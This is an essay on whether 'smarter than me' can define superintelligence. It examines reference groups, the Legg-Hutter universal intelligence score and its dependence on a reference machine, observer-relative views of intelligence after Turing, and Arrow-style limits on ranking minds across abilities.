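# Relative definitions of superintelligence: is "smarter than me" a coherent way to recognise a more capable mind?

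## What do people mean when they call a mind superintelligent?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most people who use the word today are thinking of computer systems, although the usual definitions would also cover an enhanced brain or some other kind of mind. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "superintelligence" in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and popularised the term with a best-selling book in 2014.

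Both men defined superintelligence by what it surpasses, and nearly everyone after them has done the same. Such a definition is relative because it sets a level of ability by comparison with someone or something else, its reference group. The shortest is the everyday phrase "smarter than me", which people readily apply to teachers, doctors and chess opponents. The comparison becomes a problem when a mind may be smarter than everyone, because whoever makes it then lacks the ability they are describing. Can a comparison still define such a mind, and could anyone use it to recognise one?

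Researchers usually place superintelligence above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do most of the cognitive work a person can. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who independently coined it in 2001 for a book title. AGI is also defined by comparison with humans, and researchers differ over which humans to use. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult".

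### Reference group, range and margin

Good defined his machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used the definition to argue that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. This argument only requires the machine to surpass humans at designing machines, but later writers kept the broader requirement that it surpass them at all intellectual activities.

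Bostrom first defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) quotes a later definition from his 2014 book, in which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another version from the same book, with "the best current human minds" as the reference group, and reports that Bostrom concedes that it is vague.

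Each of these definitions specifies a reference group, a range of tasks, and the margin by which the system must outperform the group. Authors vary these independently. In the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that surpass "every human in most professions". The "Levels of AGI" scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), grades systems by percentiles of skilled adults except at the top level, where the system must outperform all humans.

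| Definition | Reference group | Range of tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | any person, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | humans, without saying which | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly" |
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | every human | most professions | "greatly" |
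| "Levels of AGI", top level | all humans | general, as opposed to narrow | any lead at all |

The range of problems considered can by itself decide whether a mind counts as superintelligent. Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that, averaged over all possible problems, the AI of that time was already smarter than any human, a result he called somewhat controversial. He pointed out that computers can run any algorithm a human uses, while humans cannot emulate some algorithms that computers run. Sotos reserves "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds humans in one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator. His diagram of a true superintelligence shows it ahead in 17 of 20 domains, which is one way of reading "virtually all".

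Authors seldom put a number on the margin, but *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does. Its top level also specifies the reference group, a vetted set of expert ensembles, and the range, a battery of task families. To reach that level, a system must beat the experts in every family, which means that the gap between its average score and theirs, divided by the standard error of that gap, must reach a threshold such as 2.

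This test is exact, but it establishes only that the lead is real, whereas Good's "far" was about the lead's size. A standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so the required lead shrinks too. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, the required lead is 4 points for a family of 25 tasks but only 0.4 for a family of 2,500.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, come closer to measuring the size of the difference by using standard deviations of the human population. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 13.20, or 1.99 standard deviations above average. On a test of visual reasoning, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below average. However, the two figures have different reference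 groups, since Morris and colleagues describe the people in the first as experts and those in the second simply as human. They also suggest capping all scores at about three standard deviations so that extreme values do not dominate the profile. That is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes the range where a superintelligence would score.

### One system, three verdicts

This example uses an invented AI system and an invented benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. This one covers 20 fields, from chemistry to contract law, with 100 problems in each. Every problem has a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. The range is 17 of the 20 fields, and the margin is double the reference group's score. The system solves 60 problems in every field.

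A novice with a school education solves 10 problems in each field. The system solves 60, so it is superintelligent relative to the novice. Specialists working in their own fields, such as a chemist on the chemistry and a lawyer on the contract law, solve 40 each. The system beats them in all 20 fields but doesn't double anyone's score, so by this rule it is better than the specialists but not superintelligent relative to them. Whole research fields, each given a year with its libraries and seminars, solve 75 each, which is more than the system does. All three verdicts are true at once, and the system's score is the same in each comparison.

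In the middle case, the result depends on whether we compare the system with one specialist across all fields or with the relevant specialist in each field. Across the entire benchmark, the chemist solves 40 problems in chemistry and 10 in each of the other 19 fields, where she is a novice. The system doubles her score in 19 of the 20 fields, so it satisfies the rule against her, and likewise against the lawyer and every other specialist. It is therefore superintelligent relative to each specialist individually, but not if we compare its score in each field with that of the field's own specialist. The two readings agree under Good's definition, because his machine must also beat the chemist at chemistry. They differ once a definition allows exceptions with "virtually all" or "practically every", so an author who allows exceptions should say which reading they mean.

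Forecasting researchers already use several levels of human performance as standards. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study that put questions to the general public and to forecasting experts. It also says that recent work defines "superforecaster-level" by the pooled predictions of experts, which is a harder standard than the typical expert working alone. A headline that a model "beats human forecasters" could refer to any of these three standards.

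Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the phrase "better than the average human", as applied to AGI, does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under the family that measures task performance and failed under three others. Under the economic family, it could not be settled without evidence about replaced labour. One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the test, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

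### The moving human baseline

Tools are the most awkward of the hidden conditions because they keep improving. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting an AI system with everything its add-on software can do to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, and ask that human participants get the same tools. This makes a single test fair, but it doesn't keep the human score constant from one decade to the next.

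In *From AGI to ASI*, first published by Google DeepMind in June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) means a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its single best member or a team of ideal size. They picture both AGI and ASI as regions on a continuum, an idea they take from the Legg-Hutter measure, a formal average of performance over all computable tasks.

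The DeepMind definition of ASI sets a higher bar than Bostrom's because it uses organisations as the standard of comparison. In 1998 Bostrom considered whether companies or the scientific community might be superintelligences and said no. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A machine that beat every living person in every field by a wide margin, but still lost to a large company's research staff, would meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's.

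But organisations acquire better technology, textbooks and schooling, which raises the level a machine must exceed to count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues take this to the extreme, arguing that humans could in principle match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then giving it the task. If that counts as human performance, no machine that humans can build and use could exceed it, so none could be called superintelligent.

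Their answer is to compare an ASI with humans who have only the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. The ASI must at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to do better in about a year.

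The date stops the baseline from rising. It also stops the humans from using AI, provided that such a group could not have built an ASI first. The definition therefore includes a factual assumption, which looks safe enough given the computers of 2010, but if it were false, the old absurdity would return. The larger problem is that nobody can assemble the reference group, so any verdict has to rest on an estimate of what those tens of thousands of people would have managed.

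The report also considers a definition that needs no base year. A system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. The report calls this "human obsolescence" and rejects it. This definition is stricter, perhaps much stricter if people can keep amplifying themselves with AI. It also makes it easy to forget that someone must still use the machine to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

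Others want to stop using humans as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to anchoring benchmarks to human baselines because systems can surpass people without imitating them. Yet its own target, a system that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", still relies on comparison with humans. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns of the opposite extreme, in which superintelligence is framed as a horizon just out of reach of a product's present users. A company can then market each small gain as a step towards superintelligence, even though the horizon recedes with every release because it is set relative to the product's current users.

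### Pesce's three kinds

*Relative Superintelligence* (Pesce, 2026), a short paper that an AI system drafted from Mark Pesce's notes, starts from the risks attached to the word "superintelligence". It distinguishes projected, relative and actual superintelligence. Projected superintelligence is an illusion. For example, people credited ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a therapist, with understanding even though they knew it was a program. Relative superintelligence is real but confined to a domain. Pesce's example is a model that finds thousands of software vulnerabilities that survived decades of human review. Actual superintelligence is superhuman across all domains.

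Pesce's "relative" superintelligence is therefore limited in range, and comes close to what Sotos calls a savant. But a definition can be relative to a reference group and still cover every domain. Pesce presents the actual kind as relative to no particular human or domain, "superintelligent full stop", yet he defines it as a system that exceeds all human capability across all domains. That is still a comparison with humans, though it includes all of them and every domain.

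Pesce adds that we do not have actual superintelligence yet but may not be far from it, and that we lack the tools to know and may never have them. If a system is superhuman in one domain, something stronger in that domain could check it. If it exceeds people in every domain, only a greater superintelligence could check it, and the people who asked for the check could not verify that one either. He draws on the programmer Steve Yegge's idea of a "discernment horizon", the hardest answer a given person can judge.

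The regress depends on the premise that one must be able to match a performance to check it. That is plainly false for some tasks. *AI as IA* (2025) lists Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, among its examples of superintelligence in a single domain, and any spectator who knew the rules could see who had won. The premise is much more plausible for a proposed economic policy or a long medical study. Pesce has a good reason for pessimism about some tasks but presents it as if it applied to all tasks.

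### Three questions that look like one

A definition of superintelligence raises three separate questions. The first is whether the definition is relative to a reference group. The second is whether the correct verdict depends on who is judging, even when the things being compared stay the same. The third is whether the judge can find out if a given system meets the definition. People arguing about superintelligence tend to move from the first question to the second or third as if they were the same.

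A comparison can be relative without depending on who makes it or whether anyone can check it. "Ben is taller than Anna" is relative, but its truth is the same for every observer, and a tape measure can settle it. If both died centuries ago and left no records, nobody can find out, but it is still true that one was taller or they were equal. In "taller than me", "me" refers to whoever is speaking. When Anna says "Ben is taller than me" and a basketball player says "no, he isn't taller than me", they don't disagree, because they have compared Ben with different people. "Smarter than me" has the same grammar. Everyone agrees on what to measure for height, but whether intelligence allows anything similar is a separate question, which the relative form doesn't settle. In the invented benchmark above, the verdict changed when the reference group changed, but a novice, a specialist and a passer-by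 who read the same score sheet would accept all three verdicts.

A definition of superintelligence depends on the observer only if it explicitly includes one. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) does this. It requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a representative rational player in at least one game, never lose out to that player in any game, and never use a strategy that human experts judge to be below average. The first two conditions are relative to the player but don't depend on an observer. The third does, because a different panel of experts might reach a different verdict on exactly the same moves. The paper calls this condition subjective. It is also easy to check, since one can ask the panel.

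Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" is ambiguous. If each judge chooses the domains according to their own interests, whether a mind counts as superintelligent depends on who is judging. If an author fixes the list of domains beforehand, the list is part of the comparison and the result doesn't depend on the judge.

The DeepMind bar has the opposite properties to the experts' panel. Once the tasks are fixed, whether a machine would outdo those tens of thousands of experts does not depend on who asks, but it is very hard to find out. Beating Kasparov at chess is also a relative standard, and anyone could see from the games whether a machine had met it. So relative definitions differ in whether they depend on the observer and in whether people can tell when something meets them.

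Anthony Aguirre treats two of the questions as one in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He writes that superintelligence could perform intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can, and is therefore "by definition unpredictable by us". The first claim compares the system's abilities with those of humans. The second concerns what an observer can know, and it does not follow from the first. Someone who cannot guess a chess engine's next move can still predict with great confidence that it will win. Dice, meanwhile, are unpredictable without being intelligent. Defining superintelligence without reference to humans would not make it easier to recognise. Genewein and colleagues place Universal AI, the agent with the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure, at the far end of their continuum. Its definition mentions no reference group, but no computer can run it.

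## Is intelligence in the system or in the eye of the observer?

The mathematician Alan Turing wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery* for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he argued that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on its properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan behind it, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. One person might therefore consider an object intelligent and another not, because the second had "found out the rules of its behaviour".

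Turing illustrated this with a chess experiment, an idealised form of one he had carried out. A poor player, C, plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person, B, who follows written rules for choosing moves, using pencil and paper as a computer would. C may find it hard to tell which opponent he has. Only B knows the rules, so moves that look like thought to C look like clerical work to B, though both would agree about who had won.

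Turing's sentence is about what people *regard* as intelligent. A psychologist could accept it and still hold that one of the two men is mistaken. But if Turing meant that the observer partly determines what *is* intelligent, then "smarter than me" depends on who is judging, unlike "taller than me".

### Colour or water?

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing did mean that. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*, reads "emotional concept" as what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose correct use depends partly on how observers respond. Colour is the usual example. On this account, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing’s Three Senses of “Emotional”*, gives beauty and moral goodness as further examples.

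Her main evidence is the design of Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. Turing counted the interrogator's mistakes and compared them with the mistakes interrogators make when a man pretends to be a woman. He could have given the machine a set of tasks if he had only wanted to measure its behaviour. Proudfoot derives the criterion that a computer thinks if, in the actual world and with no limit on topics, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the game. Passing is enough but not required, since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail.

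Proudfoot denies that this puts intelligence in the eye of the beholder, because the criterion specifies who the observers are and the conditions they work in. The interrogator must not be an expert on machines. The game hides the computer so that its appearance doesn't count against it, and makes the interrogator compare it with a real person, which discourages the interrogator from attributing a mind too readily. Turing called it absurd to settle whether machines can think with a Gallup poll. Her earlier paper, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, goes further and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether something is intelligent. Even then, two people who disagree about a machine could run the game and find out which of them is right, because the answer depends on what average interrogators are like and not on either person's own opinion.

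Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing held a response-dependent view but thinks Proudfoot has chosen the wrong kind. In Proudfoot's version, being intelligent is just appearing intelligent to the right observer, as being red might be just looking red. Wheeler prefers a comparison with water. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, but it turned out to be H2O, and we now settle hard cases by chemistry. A sample of H2O that didn't look or feel like water would still be water, and a lookalike with a different chemistry would not. On this view, the interrogators' responses provisionally identify the intelligent things, but whether something is intelligent ultimately depends on some underlying pattern of computation.

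Wheeler's best argument concerns an expert who refuses to call a program intelligent because she can predict what it will do. Turing surely thought such experts could be wrong. Wheeler argues that, on Proudfoot's account, the expert is wrong only because she disagrees with people who know less about machines than she does. On Wheeler's own account, there is a fact for her to be wrong about. He also suspects that Proudfoot's account is circular, because judging is itself an exercise of intelligence, whereas having a sensation of red is not an instance of being red. He presents this as a threat to Proudfoot's account but doesn't claim it is fatal.

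On Wheeler's reading, intelligence is again a property of the system, but this requires the things we call intelligent to share a computational pattern, as samples of water share a chemistry. He leaves open what that pattern is. If there turned out to be none, we would have no basis for saying that the interrogators had judged wrongly.

Neither reading lets us compare minds above the human level. The game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, and Proudfoot notes that a machine has to disguise its speed and accuracy at arithmetic to avoid being caught. A machine far more able than the interrogator would, at best, get the same result as a competent mimic.

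### Surprise and success

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam make a more sweeping case that intelligence is in the eye of the observer. In *What is intelligent life?*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, they call it a "hominin-shaped heuristic", a shortcut that helped our ancestors notice useful traits in one another. Planning, speech, counting and tool use tend to occur together in people, so a single word was good enough. Other animals often have some of these abilities without the others. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but exists only for someone who stands at the right angle and has the right kind of eyes.

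Desmond and Haslam think we call something intelligent when it surprises us by achieving an outcome that our own model of the world didn't lead us to expect. For example, people are impressed that jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a route to their prey and follow it after losing sight of the target. Once we learn how something was done, the surprise fades and, like Turing's second man, we stop seeing it as intelligent. Chess stopped looking like a mark of true intelligence once machines could beat grandmasters.

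But the essay concedes that our discovery changed nothing about what the spiders had been doing all along. Whether a spider reaches its prey doesn't depend on how much its behaviour surprises an observer. Someone who has read a chess engine's code will lose to it just as surely as someone who hasn't. Wheeler quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Observers make these attributions, but the system's behaviour determines whether the predictions are correct.

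Desmond and Haslam make a stronger case about which successes we count. They ask what success might look like to a tardigrade, and whether a mantis shrimp would be impressed that we can beat it at checkers. If we choose tasks based on human interests, a ranking will reflect those interests even when every result in it is a fact. A measure that covered every possible task would seem to avoid this problem.

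### The Legg-Hutter score

The best-known attempt at such a measure comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a number. An agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but a capable agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. The score of an agent π is

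$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

The weights are a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Test-takers are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

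The formula includes no other agent, so the score, unlike Good's and Bostrom's definitions, isn't relative to a reference group. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, the Universal AI mentioned earlier, which always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward under these weights. The score can't be computed exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

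Legg and Hutter considered the measure unbiased because it rests on universal computation rather than any culture's choice of problems. However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes every K value by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can simulate another using a translation program. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, but the score uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

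Changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose that only two environments matter. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the second, and agent B does the opposite. On one reference machine, the first environment takes 2 bits to describe and the second takes 10. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/1,024, so A scores 256 times as much as B. On another machine the two lengths are swapped, and B scores 256 times as much as A. Neither agent's behaviour has changed, and each description length has changed by only 8 bits.

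### Leike and Hutter's result

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by one of the score's inventors, proves a much stronger result. The proof starts with any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), however dull, and constructs an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment a large weight, so on that machine the dull policy scores almost as high as any policy can. AIXI, if designed for a different machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

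An AIXI designed for the rigged machine would also never correct its false prediction that deviating will be punished. The prediction makes it conform, and while it conforms, the punishing environment is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter contrast this with predicting a sequence, where switching machines adds only a limited number of errors. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a "relative theory".

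Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that the theory doesn't rule out perverse choices of machine, but not how far two sensible choices would disagree. A defender could reply that nobody would choose a perverse machine, and Leike and Hutter call the machine in another of their constructions unnatural. This reply would work if somebody could say which machine is the natural one, but they report that attempts to identify it have failed.

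A superintelligence with a large enough lead would stay ahead whichever machine is used, but such a lead may be impossible even against a weak opponent. If two machines never differ by more than *c* bits, switching between them changes each agent's score by a factor of at most 2^*c*. An agent that leads by a factor of more than 2^(2*c*) is therefore certain to stay ahead. With a difference of 8 bits, the lead would have to exceed 65,536 to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the weights can be chosen so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. Since no score exceeds 1, no agent can then beat the random one by more than a factor of two.

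We can't avoid the choice by dropping the weights. Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal: no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Without weights, therefore, no agent outranks any other. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that the weights make the score depend almost completely on the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

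### Agents, devices and open-ended systems

Other researchers have deliberately built the frame or the observer into their definitions, as Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg did for agency in *Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency* (2018).

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when we describe it by a goal that it pursues. Suppose a dot on a grid always ends up on the same square, going round any wall in its way. "It heads for that square" is much shorter than a list of its moves. If the dot simply moves right at every step, the mechanical rule is just as short and the goal adds nothing. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate from a system's behaviour how likely it is to be an agent.

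The answer depends on the probabilities assigned beforehand and on the languages used to describe rules and goals. Once these are fixed, anyone who does the calculation gets the same answer. Turing's two men differ in a more ordinary way, because the second knows a rule the first hasn't found. Telling the first man the rule might remove their disagreement without any change of frame.

David Abel and colleagues argue more broadly in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a frame, because each property that philosophers have considered essential to agency depends on one. For instance, we have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. A thermostat on its own only opens and closes a switch, but together with a boiler it keeps a house warm. Their argument is philosophical rather than a theorem, and someone who rejected their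 list of essential properties could resist it.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. They are novel if an observer who stops learning at some point would find later products harder and harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes a later one easier to predict. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, can meet both conditions for a human player who studies its games. It stops being open-ended for that player once it is so far ahead that the player can no longer learn from it.

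AlphaZero's strength doesn't drop when a student stops learning from it, and a better student might still be learning. Open-endedness in this sense therefore depends on the observer, while strength at chess does not. Anyone who used open-endedness to measure chess strength would rate a machine lower because it had become too good for the observer to learn from.

### A blunder or a brilliant move?

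Observers also need to know what a system is trying to do. If a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it for nothing, and plays like this in every game, there are at least three possible explanations.

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves | The queen move is |
|---|---|---|
| to win | always picks the worst move for her goal | a blunder |
| to lose, perhaps to please a child | always picks the best move for her goal | brilliant |
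| nothing in particular | follows a fixed habit | neither |

All three explanations predict the same moves in every game, because the worst move for winning is also the best move for losing. Watching more games therefore won't show which one is right.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and represents its competence. Many different pairs produce the same behaviour, and they showed that absurd pairs like those in the table are about as simple as any pair can be. For example, one can always describe an agent as perfectly rational and wanting only to do whatever it does. Even a complete record of behaviour, combined with a preference for simple explanations,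 is therefore not enough to determine an agent's goals or its competence.

People can judge each other's intelligence because they make further assumptions, for example that a tournament player wants to win. These assumptions are usually safe for humans, who share much of their psychology, but less safe for an unfamiliar kind of mind. A strange move may come from a player who understands the game better than we do, understands it less well, or wants something other than a win.

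Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by stipulating that the agent's goal is to maximise reward from its environment. Even a very able agent could score badly if it cared about something else. They accept this on the grounds that intelligence which never serves a goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable for measuring useful machines, but it means a low score can reflect a lack of interest or ability.

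### Does "relative to a frame" mean "arbitrary"?

A property can be relative to an observer and still be objective, as velocity is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the platform. Everyone who uses the same frame gets the same figure, and adding the train's speed converts the first figure into the second. If another passenger walks forward at 3 km/h, the first is 2 km/h faster in both frames, so switching between them doesn't change which passenger is faster.

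The work on agency and open-endedness doesn't support the charge of arbitrariness. Two people who draw a thermostat's boundary in different places are asking different questions. So are two people if one asks whether AlphaZero is learnable for a beginner and the other asks whether it is learnable for a grandmaster. They can settle their disagreement by stating the frame or the observer. But showing that agency needs a frame doesn't provide anything like the rule for adding velocities, so the comparison with physics is incomplete.

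Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't support it either. Their result limits what an observer can infer from behaviour. If the chess player knows she is trying to lose, there is still a fact about her competence that her moves alone don't reveal. The theorem also doesn't apply when the goal is fixed in advance, as when we ask how well a system would do at winning chess games.

Leike and Hutter's theorem supports the charge that intelligence is in the eye of the observer, at least for the universal score. Observers who specify the same reference machine will agree on the score, just as observers who specify the same frame of reference agree on a velocity. But changing the machine can reverse which of two agents scores higher, and "smarter" is a claim about that order. If no reference machine is better than any other, it is arbitrary to claim that one mind is more intelligent than another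 across all computable environments.

A ranking isn't arbitrary if there is a reason to prefer its weights to others. A hospital that wants to know whether a system diagnoses patients better than its doctors has such a reason, because its patients determine which cases matter and how much. The resulting ranking reflects the hospital's purposes, but the system's makers could not reverse it by describing the cases in another programming language.

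## Can minds be ranked from less to more intelligent?

A hospital can rank diagnostic systems because its patients determine how much weight each domain gets. Someone who calls one mind smarter than another usually has no such basis for choosing weights, but doesn't need one if the first mind dominates the second, meaning that it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. If Ana matches or beats Ben at everything from algebra to reading faces, no choice of weights can put Ben ahead of her.

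Dominance gives only a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be ranked. If Ana is better at algebra and Ben is better at reading faces, neither dominates the other. They are not tied, because if they were, a slight improvement in Ben's algebra would put him ahead. Instead, they remain unranked as long as Ana is still better at algebra.

Unranked pairs soon become the normal case. Suppose two minds have *n* independent abilities, with no ties and an even chance of either mind being better at each. Ana leads in all *n* with probability 2^(−*n*), and so does Ben, so the chance that one of them dominates the other is

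$$2 \times 2^{-n} = 2^{1-n}$$

If abilities were independent and there were no ties, one mind would dominate the other, meaning it was better at every ability, in one pair in two for two abilities, one in four for three, and one in 512 for ten. Real abilities tend to be positively correlated, so dominance is more common than this.

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) compares algorithms on several criteria at once and deliberately allows two of them to be incomparable.

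### Counting wins

We could rank the other pairs by saying that the smarter mind is the one that does better in more domains. Suppose three AI systems rank as follows on three abilities.

| | Proof | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are compared on proof, planning and persuasion. A beats B at proof and persuasion, B beats C at proof and planning, and C beats A at planning and persuasion. If the smarter of two systems is the one that wins in more domains, then A is smarter than B, B is smarter than C, and C is smarter than A, so there is no smartest system.

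In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a cycle like this in published results for three older language models. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. They searched combinations of models and criteria and found cycles in 51 of the test's 57 subjects.

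These cycles are more relevant to choosing a product than to understanding intelligence, because speed and brevity are not kinds of thinking. But Gordienko and colleagues also found that cycles become a problem when the criteria measure different things, which should apply to abilities too. Their rankings contained no cycles when they used three measures of accuracy, but about 19% were inconsistent when they used one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

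### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other methods have the same problem as counting wins. His theorem concerns elections, where a method has to turn the voters' rankings of the candidates into one overall ranking. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) applies it to words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several underlying dimensions. For "intelligent", abilities replace voters and minds replace candidates. With at least two abilities and three minds, no method can satisfy every assumption in the left-hand column.

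| Assumption given up | What one can then do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking has no cycles | Count wins | There may be no smartest mind |
| Every pair gets a ranking | Use dominance | Many pairs have no verdict |
| Only the order within each ability counts | Add up weighted scores | Someone must choose the weights |
| The method covers every possible mix of strengths | Count wins among minds with suitable profiles | Unusual minds may get no verdict |
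| Only the two minds being compared matter | Average each mind's ranks | Adding a third mind can reverse the other two |
| No single ability always decides | Rank by proof alone, and use the rest to break ties | A tiny lead at proof outweighs everything else |
| A mind that is better at everything ranks higher | Call all minds equal | Being better at everything counts for nothing |

Averaging ranks is common in AI testing, but adding one model can change the order of the others. In an example from Gordienko and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models on a history test, two places above GPT-3.5. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed.

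D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider the last assumption in the table "almost incontestable". They doubt that everyday comparisons leave as many pairs unranked as dominance does. They are more sympathetic to weighted scores, and accept that many weightings are reasonable. On their account, "Ana is smarter than Ben" is definitely true if it holds on every acceptable weighting, definitely false if it fails on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.

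They also consider ignoring unrealistic mixes of strengths. We might not care if a method for ranking intelligence fails for someone with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, because such people are rare. Even for humans this may not be enough, since weaker versions of the assumption that a method must handle every mix lead to similar impossibility results. Ignoring unusual mixes is unlikely to work for AI, where lopsided profiles are common.

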